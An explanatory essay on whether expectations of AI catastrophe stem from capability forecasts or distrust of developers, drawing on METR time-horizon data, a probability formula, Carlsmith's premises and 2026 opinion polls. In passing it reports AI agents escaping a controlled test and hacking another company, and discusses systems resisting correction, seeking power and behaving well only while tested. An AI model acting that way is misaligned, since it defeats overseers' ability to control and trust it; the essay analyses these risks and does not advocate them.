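# Why people expect catastrophe from AI: forecasts of capability or distrust of developers

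## What is being explained, and the two explanations

People who expect catastrophe from artificial intelligence believe that advanced AI will kill very many people, end humanity or permanently remove human control, or that there is a substantial chance it will. They include members of the public, AI researchers and employees of the companies that build the most capable systems. The subject reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) recounts how, within ten days, a researcher resigned from the developer Anthropic with a warning about human survival, and the chief executives of five rival companies called for slower development.

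There are two common explanations of why people expect catastrophe from AI. One is capability extrapolation, in which people see how fast AI systems are improving and expect this to continue until the systems are dangerous. The other is developer distrust, in which people doubt that the companies building the systems will prevent serious harm.

Elliot Callender, a protest organizer who spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI, bases his fear on what AI will become. He told Marketplace, in *Only in San Francisco* (2026), that once AI is superhuman it will break out, "and then it's game over." Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic and had also worked at OpenAI, focuses on how the two companies behave. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Fortune,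 2026). The two differ in emphasis, since Coxon also expects AI to become powerful enough to hack anything, and Callender presumably has views about OpenAI, given that he chose to protest there.

### Worry, probability, priority and policy support

Pollsters measure attitudes to AI risk in at least four ways, which are easy to confuse. Worry is how much the risk troubles a person. A stated probability is the chance a person gives to a defined outcome, preferably by a defined date. When the outcome is an existential catastrophe, people in the field informally call this number P(doom). Priority is how much importance a person thinks society should give the risk compared with other problems. Policy support is approval of a particular measure, and it can depend on how strict the measure is. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

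An older survey shows that people can consider extinction from AI a global priority and still worry little about AI in their daily lives. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed 2,407 US adults and used their answers to estimate the views of all US adults. An estimated 59 percent agreed with a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yet 68 percent worried "only a little bit" or less about negative effects of AI in their daily lives. Since these shares add up to 127 percent, at least 27 percent of adults must have held both views. The median answer for the probability of extinction by 2100 was 15 percent and the mean was 26 percent, but the most common answer was about 1 percent.

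Someone who answered 1 percent could seldom think about AI and score low on worry, yet still agree that the risk deserves priority, because a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Her reasoning fits the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of risk, which *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) adopts and which combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences. She might still oppose a pause in development because she thinks it would fail. Rethink Priorities itself warned that agreement with the sentence may not carry over to support for specific policies.

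The reverse combination exists too. Skye Gunasekaran, a researcher at a software company whom Marketplace met at the same San Francisco picnic as Callender, supports international cooperation to slow the race. She said there were plenty of reasons for it without bringing in the end of the world, and pointed to past hacking incidents. She and Callender would be on the same side in a poll on slowing AI.

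People can also consider a risk a low priority without thinking it unlikely. Rethink Priorities examined why some people rejected the 2023 sentence and found that 23.4 percent of them disputed that AI would cause extinction. Others thought different threats were more pressing or saw AI as a danger for later.

Question format also strongly affects the results. When Rethink Priorities offered verbal answers in an earlier survey, an estimated 66 percent of adults chose "not at all likely" for extinction from AI. Asked for a percentage instead, only about 13 percent would give exactly zero. Many people probably count a small percentage as "not at all likely," since few are likely to have changed their minds that much between the two surveys. Broad concern scores have a different weakness, which is that people can score high without fearing extinction. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025)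 used a US survey that asked about eight possible outcomes of AI development, including a robot recommending cancer treatment and a threat to the respondent's job. The researchers sensibly measured support for further development separately.

The wording of a survey question can also build an explanation into the answer. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at Soares's Harvard talk on his co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention." Before the talk, the median answer fell between 40 and 60 percent. AI researchers who answered almost the same question in 2023, without that assumption, gave a median of 5 percent. Much of the gap surely comes from who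 attends such a talk. But the assumption also excludes action by regulators, so respondents who trust them to step in cannot express that trust. The audience's confidence averaged 2.72 on a scale of 1 to 5 before the talk, so some of the high probabilities may have been tentative guesses.

### Capability extrapolation and developer distrust

Capability extrapolation means projecting measured growth in what AI systems can do to a future level at which they could cause catastrophe. It requires believing that the growth is real, that it will continue, and that a system at the projected level could do the damage. Many people add a feedback loop, in which a system that can improve its own intelligence becomes better at improving itself, and so may pass human ability in a short time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to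 Irving John Good in 1965.

Developer distrust is the belief that AI companies lack the competence, motives or outside accountability needed to prevent serious harm. A person may doubt one of these without doubting the others.

Doubt about competence is the suspicion that developers cannot handle what they build, even if they want to. In summer 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Someone who blames the incident on sloppy testing doubts OpenAI's competence.

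A harsher form of distrust is doubt about developers' motives. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, calls the industry's leaders "self-interested billionaires" and says nobody can trust the industry to regulate itself. On this view, a company would cut corners even if it had no rivals, because caution costs money.

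Developers can race under competitive pressure without having bad motives. *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026) reports Coxon's argument that Anthropic understands the danger but keeps racing because its leaders do not trust other companies to build superintelligence (AI more capable than any human) safely. A binding agreement among the developers ought to relieve this doubt, but it would do little for Greer's. People disagree about how much of the race comes from pressure and how much from motive. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks that the companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop on their own, according to the Czech site SMARTmania in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

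The remaining doubt is whether anyone outside the company can hold it accountable by inspecting, overruling or penalizing it. In a passage that The Washington Times (2026) reprinted, Coxon called the race a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (a workplace messaging service). A person can think well of a company's staff and still object that nobody elected them to take the risk.

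Distrust of government is a separate attitude, though it compounds this last doubt. People who distrust the companies can still expect regulators to protect them, unless they distrust regulators too. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the government lets AI companies "do whatever they want," in an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The poll found that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI.

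Distrust of the technology differs from distrust of its developers, and it can make people less likely to expect catastrophe. A person who finds chatbots unreliable may conclude that AI is too weak to threaten anybody. Studies do not always separate the two kinds of distrust. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, coded posts by whether they expressed trust or distrust in AI "models or companies." A complaint about a chatbot inventing facts and a complaint about a dishonest executive would both count as distrust.

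People can also strongly distrust AI companies without expecting catastrophe. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru calls the chief executives the real existential risk. According to Swoboda and colleagues, she has also called talk of AI as an existential threat a diversion.

### Rival explanations

The most serious rival explanation is control difficulty, the belief that even a careful developer would struggle to keep a very capable system to its intended purpose. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate it with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and could not eat because his food turned to gold. They add that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running and gather resources, so it may resist correction. Evan Hubinger, who researches alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic,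 puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He believes his employer is "trying its best," but says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Neither distrust of motives nor extrapolation of capabilities alone accounts for his answer.

The belief that AI is hard to control is easily confused with doubt about developers' competence. The escape of the OpenAI agents could be evidence for either. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether the person would still expect catastrophe if the most careful institution imaginable were in charge.

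Fear of job loss may make people see AI as dangerous in general. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Los Angeles Times that his chief concern was people losing their jobs, including him. In one national poll, about twice as many Americans saw a high risk of job losses as of extinction, The Pulse of NH reports in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Fiction may also contribute to the fear, since films show machines turning on their makers. Theusch himself brought up *The Terminator*.

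People may also accept a warning because a prominent figure gives it. Some of these warnings come from organized campaigns. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, decided his field now needed communicators more than further findings. It is unclear how distrust interacts with the influence of prominent figures. Fight for the Future, for example, told readers to distrust the industry's leaders in general but believe their warnings about the danger.

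Finally, general pessimism is a tendency to expect the worst of everything, including AI. Rethink Priorities suggested detecting it by asking the same people how likely they think several different extinction threats are. If a respondent gives 20 percent for each, their answer about AI is little evidence of a concern specific to AI.

These explanations may apply differently to misuse, in which people use AI to hurt others, and to loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them. Quinnipiac University found in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that more Americans worry about harmful human use than about autonomous agents. A person can fear misuse without imagining a superhuman system, since it would be enough for AI to help a malicious user build a weapon.

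### Why the answer may differ between groups

The public, AI researchers and forecasters, and laboratory employees have very different evidence. A truck driver can see that chatbots have improved, but he cannot inspect a company's safety tests. He has to decide whom to believe, so trust, party loyalty and familiar stories have more influence on what he expects.

Researchers can judge technical progress for themselves, but they may not know the arguments about AI's dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Their lower concern may partly reflect which arguments they have encountered. Forecasters, who regularly estimate probabilities, may be easier to study because they can break a forecast into parts and say which part caused it to change.

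Employees have the best evidence for both explanations because they see unreleased systems and watch their managers make decisions, but their views also affect whether they stay. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risks, while Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight, according to SMARTmania. If this pattern is general, employees who stay will tend to trust their employers more than those who resign, and interviews with former employees will make distrust seem more common than it is among current staff.

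Even the same number may mean different things to each group. In an AI lab, a P(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, as Axios observes in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), whereas almost nobody would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

### The cause of a belief and its justification

Distrust is a cause of a person's expectation of catastrophe if that person would expect it less after coming to trust the developers, with everything else unchanged. The same test applies to capability growth, and both can be causes at once. The test is demanding because attitudes that rise together may have a common source. In an example from the wider debate, some critics claim that talk of existential risk drives investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for this and propose a simpler order of events, in which ChatGPT attracted the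 investment and the faster development then raised the concern.

Knowing why people expect catastrophe does not show whether they are right. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. AI could be dangerous even if distrust of billionaires were Greer's only reason for thinking so, and a belief that someone reached by studying performance charts could still be wrong. In their paper, Swoboda and colleagues avoid this fallacy by setting out three popular arguments against AI existential risk as premises and conclusions, without regard to who made them.

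Where a belief comes from affects how much it should count as evidence for other people. If Coxon distrusts his former employers because of what he saw while working for them, his distrust is evidence about them. A person whose expectation comes entirely from *The Terminator* would hold it whether or not real systems were dangerous, so even a million people like her would not be evidence of danger, though they could all be right.

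## How each explanation works and what it predicts

Capability extrapolation usually starts from a measured trend. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the AI often finishes several times faster.

### Projecting capability a year ahead

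To measure a time horizon, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the AI system on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

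The latest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which METR published in November. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who relays an account in The Information. Suppose that a work week is 40 hours and that the figure refers to a 50 percent success rate. The horizon H after t months is then

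H = 40 hours × 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time in months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year and reaches 320 hours, or eight work weeks. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches about 131 hours, a little over three work weeks. After two years the two projections are much further apart, at 2,560 hours (more than a working year) and about 430 hours (eleven work weeks).

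METR's data support both doubling times because the trend has become steeper. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at 196.5 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At the 89-day rate, the horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year. The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with a larger set of 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 percent.

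The starting value is less certain than the growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon might really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. With a four-month doubling time, an error that large shifts the date AI reaches a given horizon by about five months. This matters little for a forecast a decade ahead but a lot for someone who expects catastrophe next year. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the growth rate.

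These projections assume that the doubling time stays constant. People who expect AI to speed up AI research think that each doubling will take less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. After one year, the horizon would have grown about 10-fold instead of 8-fold, a difference that would be hard to notice. After two years, it would have grown about 400-fold instead of 64-fold. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, so the pattern would have to break down before then.

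There is some evidence of such a speed-up. METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining its unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders have to take the 80 percent largely on trust. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano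 think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

### What the projection does not establish

METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions that a computer can score, so a horizon of eight work weeks would not mean that AI could do every job that takes a person eight weeks. Companies can also train AI most easily on this kind of work. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

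METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR staff considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone who thinks AI would need good judgment to overpower humanity could fully accept the software trend and still think the danger is distant.

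AI takes longer to reach the same level on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of about three hours or a little less on OpenAI's own work, a tenth to a twentieth of a work week. Part of the gap probably arises because METR times people who are new to each task. An expert in the field may need only a tenth of the time, according to an estimate Naam cites. If the gap stayed at about 13-fold and horizons doubled every four months, real work would lag by 15 months.

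Naam thinks the gap is growing instead. By his comparison, AI completes tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 percent success, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. His comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on the assumption that AI can do real tasks as long as the ones it completes on benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that progress is slow, since OpenAI's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent in seven months.

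Even a perfect forecast of capability would not be a forecast of catastrophe. A system that can do eight weeks of work might do it as intended. If it did not, its developer might notice and switch it off, or might never have released it. Joseph Carlsmith makes a related point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). In discussing the common argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because they are more intelligent, he observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

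Some people who extrapolate state the missing premises. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, who expects AI systems to be able to overpower humanity "if we go through this feedback loop." The newsletter writer Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away and everyone would then likely die. He adds that the labs could choose to stop, or others could stop them. Both forecasts start from capability and depend on how people respond to it.

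### A formula for loss of control

A simple formula makes these premises explicit. For loss of control, a person's probability of catastrophe by a given date can be written as

P = C × D × F

C is the probability that somebody builds sufficiently capable AI by that date. D is the probability that such a system is too difficult to control with ordinary care. F is the probability that developers and regulators fail to take extraordinary care or to stop.

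Each factor is conditional on those before it. D is the probability that control is too difficult if capable AI exists, and F is the probability of failure if capable AI exists and is too difficult to control with ordinary care. F should therefore reflect how companies would behave in that situation. Someone who thinks AI companies are careless today but would become careful if they saw control failing should give a lower F than the companies' present conduct suggests. Someone who expects a company close to superintelligence to face more pressure than it does now should give a higher one.

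The factors can also affect one another. Rodriguez points out that when each model helps build the next one sooner, developers have less time to check that a model is safe. Faster capability growth could then raise F even if the same people ran the companies. It could also raise D, since researchers would have less time to invent methods of control. A person who becomes more worried after seeing a steep capability trend may have changed all three numbers.

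The formula leaves out the possibility that a developer might lose control of a system that ordinary care would have kept safe, because it failed to take even that much care. If G is the probability of such negligence when ordinary care would be enough, the full expression is C × [D × F + (1 − D) × G]. If C is 0.9, D is 0.5 and F is 0.4, the original formula gives 18 percent, and a G of 0.1 raises the total to 22.5 percent. People who doubt the developers' competence would presumably give G a larger value than people who only worry about the hardest technical problems.

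The formula also assumes that extraordinary care would be enough. Someone who thinks no amount of care could control a superintelligence would count only stopping as success, so her F could be high even if she trusted the developers to do their best.

Misuse needs its own path because it does not require AI to escape control. Swoboda and colleagues describe a drug-discovery system that researchers showed could easily generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. The probability of catastrophic misuse would depend on whether AI can help somebody build a weapon of mass destruction, whether someone who intends to build one gets access to the AI, and whether safeguards fail. Distrust of developers can affect this path too, since the companies control much of the access and many of the safeguards. If a person puts loss of control at 18 percent and misuse at 5 percent and considers them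 independent, her probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.82 × 0.95, or about 22 percent.

### Why two people can disagree by a factor of 45

Suppose that person A and person B use the simple formula and give these probabilities:

| | Person A | Person B | A divided by B | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI is built (C) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 3.1% |
| Control is too difficult for ordinary care (D) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 60.5% |
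| Extraordinary care or stopping fails (F) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 36.4% |
| Catastrophe (P) | 0.18 | 0.004 | 45 | 100% |

The last column uses logarithms because the logarithm of 45 is the sum of the logarithms of 1.125, 10 and 4, which gives each factor a definite share. In percentage points, the shares would depend on the order of the changes. Adopting B's view of conduct lowers A's estimate by 13.5 points if she does it first, but by only 1.2 points if she has already adopted his views of capability and difficulty.

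A and B almost agree about capability, so it explains little of their disagreement. If A adopted B's figure of 0.8, her P would fall only from 18 to 16 percent. But her high estimate still depends on capability, since her P would fall to zero if she became convinced that nobody would build sufficiently capable AI.

Person E agrees with A about difficulty and conduct but puts the chance of capable AI at only 2 percent. E's estimate is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.4 percent, which is the same as B's, but it differs from A's only because of capability. A pollster who asked only for P(doom) could not tell B from E, although B might change his mind after a control failure and E after a striking demonstration of what AI can do.

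The explanation for a disagreement can also differ from the explanation for a change over time. Suppose A gave C a value of only 0.2 five years ago and held her present views on everything else. Her estimate would have risen from 4 percent to 18 percent since then. Capability would explain all of that increase but only 3 percent of her disagreement with B. So capability growth could be the main reason concern rises in a population, while views about control and conduct largely determine who is most concerned.

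### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith published a real calculation of this kind while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. He divided the argument that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones. The last column below shows which factor of the simpler formula each premise belongs to.

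| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Capability |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Conduct |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Control difficulty |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, with damage on the scale of more than $1 trillion | 65% | Control difficulty and conduct |
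| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | All three |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None (a judgment of value) |

The product is 5.1 percent, which Carlsmith reported as about 5 percent and called highly unstable. In May 2022 he revised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Certainty about the first premise, which concerns capability, would have raised the product only to 7.9 percent if the other premises had stayed the same, so he must have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise.

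The fourth premise is hard to classify. A system might seek power because nobody knows how to give it the right goals, or because a company deployed it in a hurry despite warning signs. Carlsmith's discussion of deployment covers both deception by AI systems and competition among developers. The fifth premise is even harder to classify, because whether humans can correct a failure depends on how powerful the systems are, how hard they are to contain and how quickly governments and companies act.

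How one sorts the fourth and fifth premises largely determines what Carlsmith's calculation implies about the two explanations. His estimate is well below 100 percent because each premise leaves some room for doubt, and logarithms can again be used to divide the total doubt among the premises. The second premise, on incentives, accounts for about 8 percent of it. If the fourth and fifth premises also count as conduct, the share for conduct rises to 53 percent. Capability accounts for 15 percent if only the first premise counts, and 45 percent if the fifth does too. So one can't cite the calculation as evidence that either capability or conduct dominates the argument without first defending a way of sorting the premises.

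*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims and adds a precondition called situational awareness, meaning that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Situational awareness is a capability, but it could also make control harder, since a system that recognizes a test could behave well until the test ends. Splitting an argument into more premises makes it easier to see where people disagree, but a single premise can still involve both capability and the difficulty of control.

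Carlsmith's version of the argument also puts less emphasis than some others on very rapid growth or recursive self-improvement, so someone could accept it without believing that AI will soon double its own rate of progress. Evidence that progress had returned to a seven-month doubling time would count heavily against a forecast of catastrophe in 2027, but much less against an argument about 2070.

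### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about when a person's expectation of catastrophe will change, but real events seldom change one factor alone.

A capability jump should make people who extrapolate expect catastrophe more, especially if they had doubted that AI would become powerful enough. It can have little effect on people who were already nearly certain. The reaction to METR's findings about Anthropic fits this pattern. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, concluded that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 after all, and Mother Jones describes growing alarm among people who fear an AI takeover. Zvi changed his forecast only slightly because he had already expected rapid progress. But METR's report also revealed that Anthropic had withheld important evidence, which could have increased distrust too.

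If distrust of developers is the cause, their misconduct should raise expectations of catastrophe even when it reveals nothing new about what AI can do. A company breaking a promise to cooperate with inspectors would be a good test. The 2026 hacking incidents don't test this well because they also showed what AI could do.

Outside audits should reassure people whose main doubt is accountability, if the auditors are independent and can act on what they find. Current arrangements may not be enough. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access similar to employees', and that OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of embedded evaluators. But Mother Jones notes that access remains at the companies' discretion. A person who doubts the companies' motives could reasonably see little improvement in an audit that a company can redact.

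An audit can also make people more worried by finding something bad, as METR's did. To test whether accountability itself reassures people, a researcher would have to ask them how worried they are after a credible audit is announced but before its results come out.

Moving development to a trusted body would test the role of distrust more directly, if the pace of progress and the technical problem stayed the same. Suppose this lowered A's F from 0.4 to 0.1. Her estimate would fall from 18 to 4.5 percent, but it would still be 11 times B's because she thinks control is harder. If the new body also slowed development, a fall in her estimate could come from greater trust or from the slower pace.

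The last test concerns people who distrust AI companies and think AI is weak. In *「超知能」近づく？*, Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender (2026) argue that the hacking incidents mainly showed poor security and that talk of runaway models shifts responsibility from companies to their products. Capability extrapolation correctly predicts that people like them are not among the most worried about catastrophe, whereas they should be if distrust were enough to make people expect it.

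However, such people do not show that distrust is unimportant. Because the formula multiplies its factors, distrust should have a much larger effect on people who expect powerful AI. If D is 0.5 and F rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimate of catastrophe rises from 0.1 to 0.9 percent for someone who gives capable AI a 2 percent chance, and from 4.5 to 40.5 percent for someone who gives it a 90 percent chance. A survey that averaged the two groups could therefore find a modest link between distrust and expecting catastrophe even if distrust had a very large effect in one of them.

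The table gives the prediction of each explanation if it were the main cause of a person's expectation and the other factors stayed fixed.

| Situation | Capability extrapolation | Developer distrust | Control difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability jumps | Expectation rises, most among people who had doubted that AI would become powerful enough | Little change, unless the companies hid the jump or handled it badly | Little change, unless the new ability makes AI harder to control |
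| A company misbehaves, with no technical news | No change | Expectation rises | No change |
| Credible outside audits arrive, before any results | No change | Expectation falls, if the auditors are independent and have real power | Little change, unless audits help to solve the technical problem |
| Development passes to a trusted body at the same pace | No change | Expectation falls sharply | Some fall if extraordinary care would work, almost none if it would not |
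| A person distrusts AI companies but thinks AI is weak | Low expectation of catastrophe | High expectation, if distrust is enough by itself | Low expectation, if the person thinks weak systems are easy to control |

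## National polls and how they changed

The capability extrapolation and developer distrust explanations each predict when a person should become more worried about AI. National polls usually report totals for a whole population, so they can test these predictions only indirectly. They are more informative when pollsters break down the answers to one question by the answers to another, or repeat a question after something has changed.

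### The polls of late 2026

In a national Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, 2026, 73 percent of US adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned). In the same poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none.

Two weeks earlier, the research firm Public First had surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico, from September 13 to 15. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the 63 percent total as "about two-thirds", though only 37 percent put the risk above moderate.

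ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13, using a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling. The Pulse of NH reports that 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 62 percent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI.

In the spring, 45 percent of the 1,099 adult citizens polled by YouGov (2026) were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. A poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, also taken before the summer, found that 27 percent called extinction from AI likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

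| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | March 31 to April 2 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| The Argument | May 29 to June 3 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico | September 13 to 15 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Politico | September 13 to 15 | A significant risk or near certainty | 37% |
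| Quinnipiac University | Released September 30 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos | October 9 to 13 | High risk of extinction | 33% |

The wording of the questions probably explains most of the spread from 27 to 73 percent. Someone who gives extinction a 1 percent chance can truthfully say she is somewhat concerned about what AI "could potentially" do, but would hardly call the risk high or the outcome likely. The stricter questions suggest that between a quarter and a little over a third of Americans expect catastrophe or think it a serious possibility. Many others think it possible enough to worry about.

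CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18 and found that most worried about AI models harming people on their own. From September 24 to 28, the Associated Press and the research center NORC asked about the pace of AI development. The Los Angeles Times reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, though people could say this without believing that control is in danger.

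When Quinnipiac asked people to choose which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Harm by humans using AI also ranked higher in CBS News polling, where people could express concern about both.

Polls differ on how partisan the fear is. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Politico's poll, a month earlier, found that 17 percent of both left-leaning and right-leaning respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, although the left was more likely to see a significant risk (26 percent against 17). CBS News concluded that views on AI do not closely follow party. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax," which may have lowered concern among Republicans, but the difference between the polls could also come from their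 wording.

An older YouGov (2025) survey shows how easily wording can create a party gap. In August 2025, YouGov asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 18 percent of Republicans chose AI or robots, compared with 12 percent of Democrats. But 56 percent of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change and 12 percent of Republicans did, so Republicans had more choices left for other threats.

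### Two majorities in one poll

Quinnipiac's 73 percent and 74 percent add up to 147 percent, so at least 47 percent of adults must be both concerned about survival and distrustful of the leaders. The overlap could be as large as 73 percent. The totals therefore don't show whether concerned adults are more or less likely than other adults to distrust the leaders.

| Adults who are both concerned and distrustful | Concerned, among people with little or no trust | Concerned, among everyone else |
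|---|---|---|
| 73% (largest possible overlap) | 99% | 0% |
| 54% (no relationship) | 73% | 73% |
| 47% (smallest possible overlap) | 64% | 100% |

Distrust and concern go together almost perfectly if the overlap is as large as possible. With the smallest possible overlap, people who trust the executives are more worried than people who distrust them, which could happen if they believed the executives' own warnings. Neither extreme is likely, but the two totals allow both.

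Choosing between these possibilities requires a cross-tabulation, which here would show the share concerned among people who trust the leaders and among people who do not. Quinnipiac's announcement reports the two questions separately. Even a strong link between concern and distrust would not show which caused the other, since someone who becomes convinced that AI could kill everyone may then stop trusting the people who build it.

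In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely, and 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Only about 2 percent did both, since 25 percent thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. AI was therefore a top issue for roughly 7 percent of the voters who thought extinction likely, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. These figures are rough because of rounding, but fear of extinction evidently does little to make AI a voting issue.

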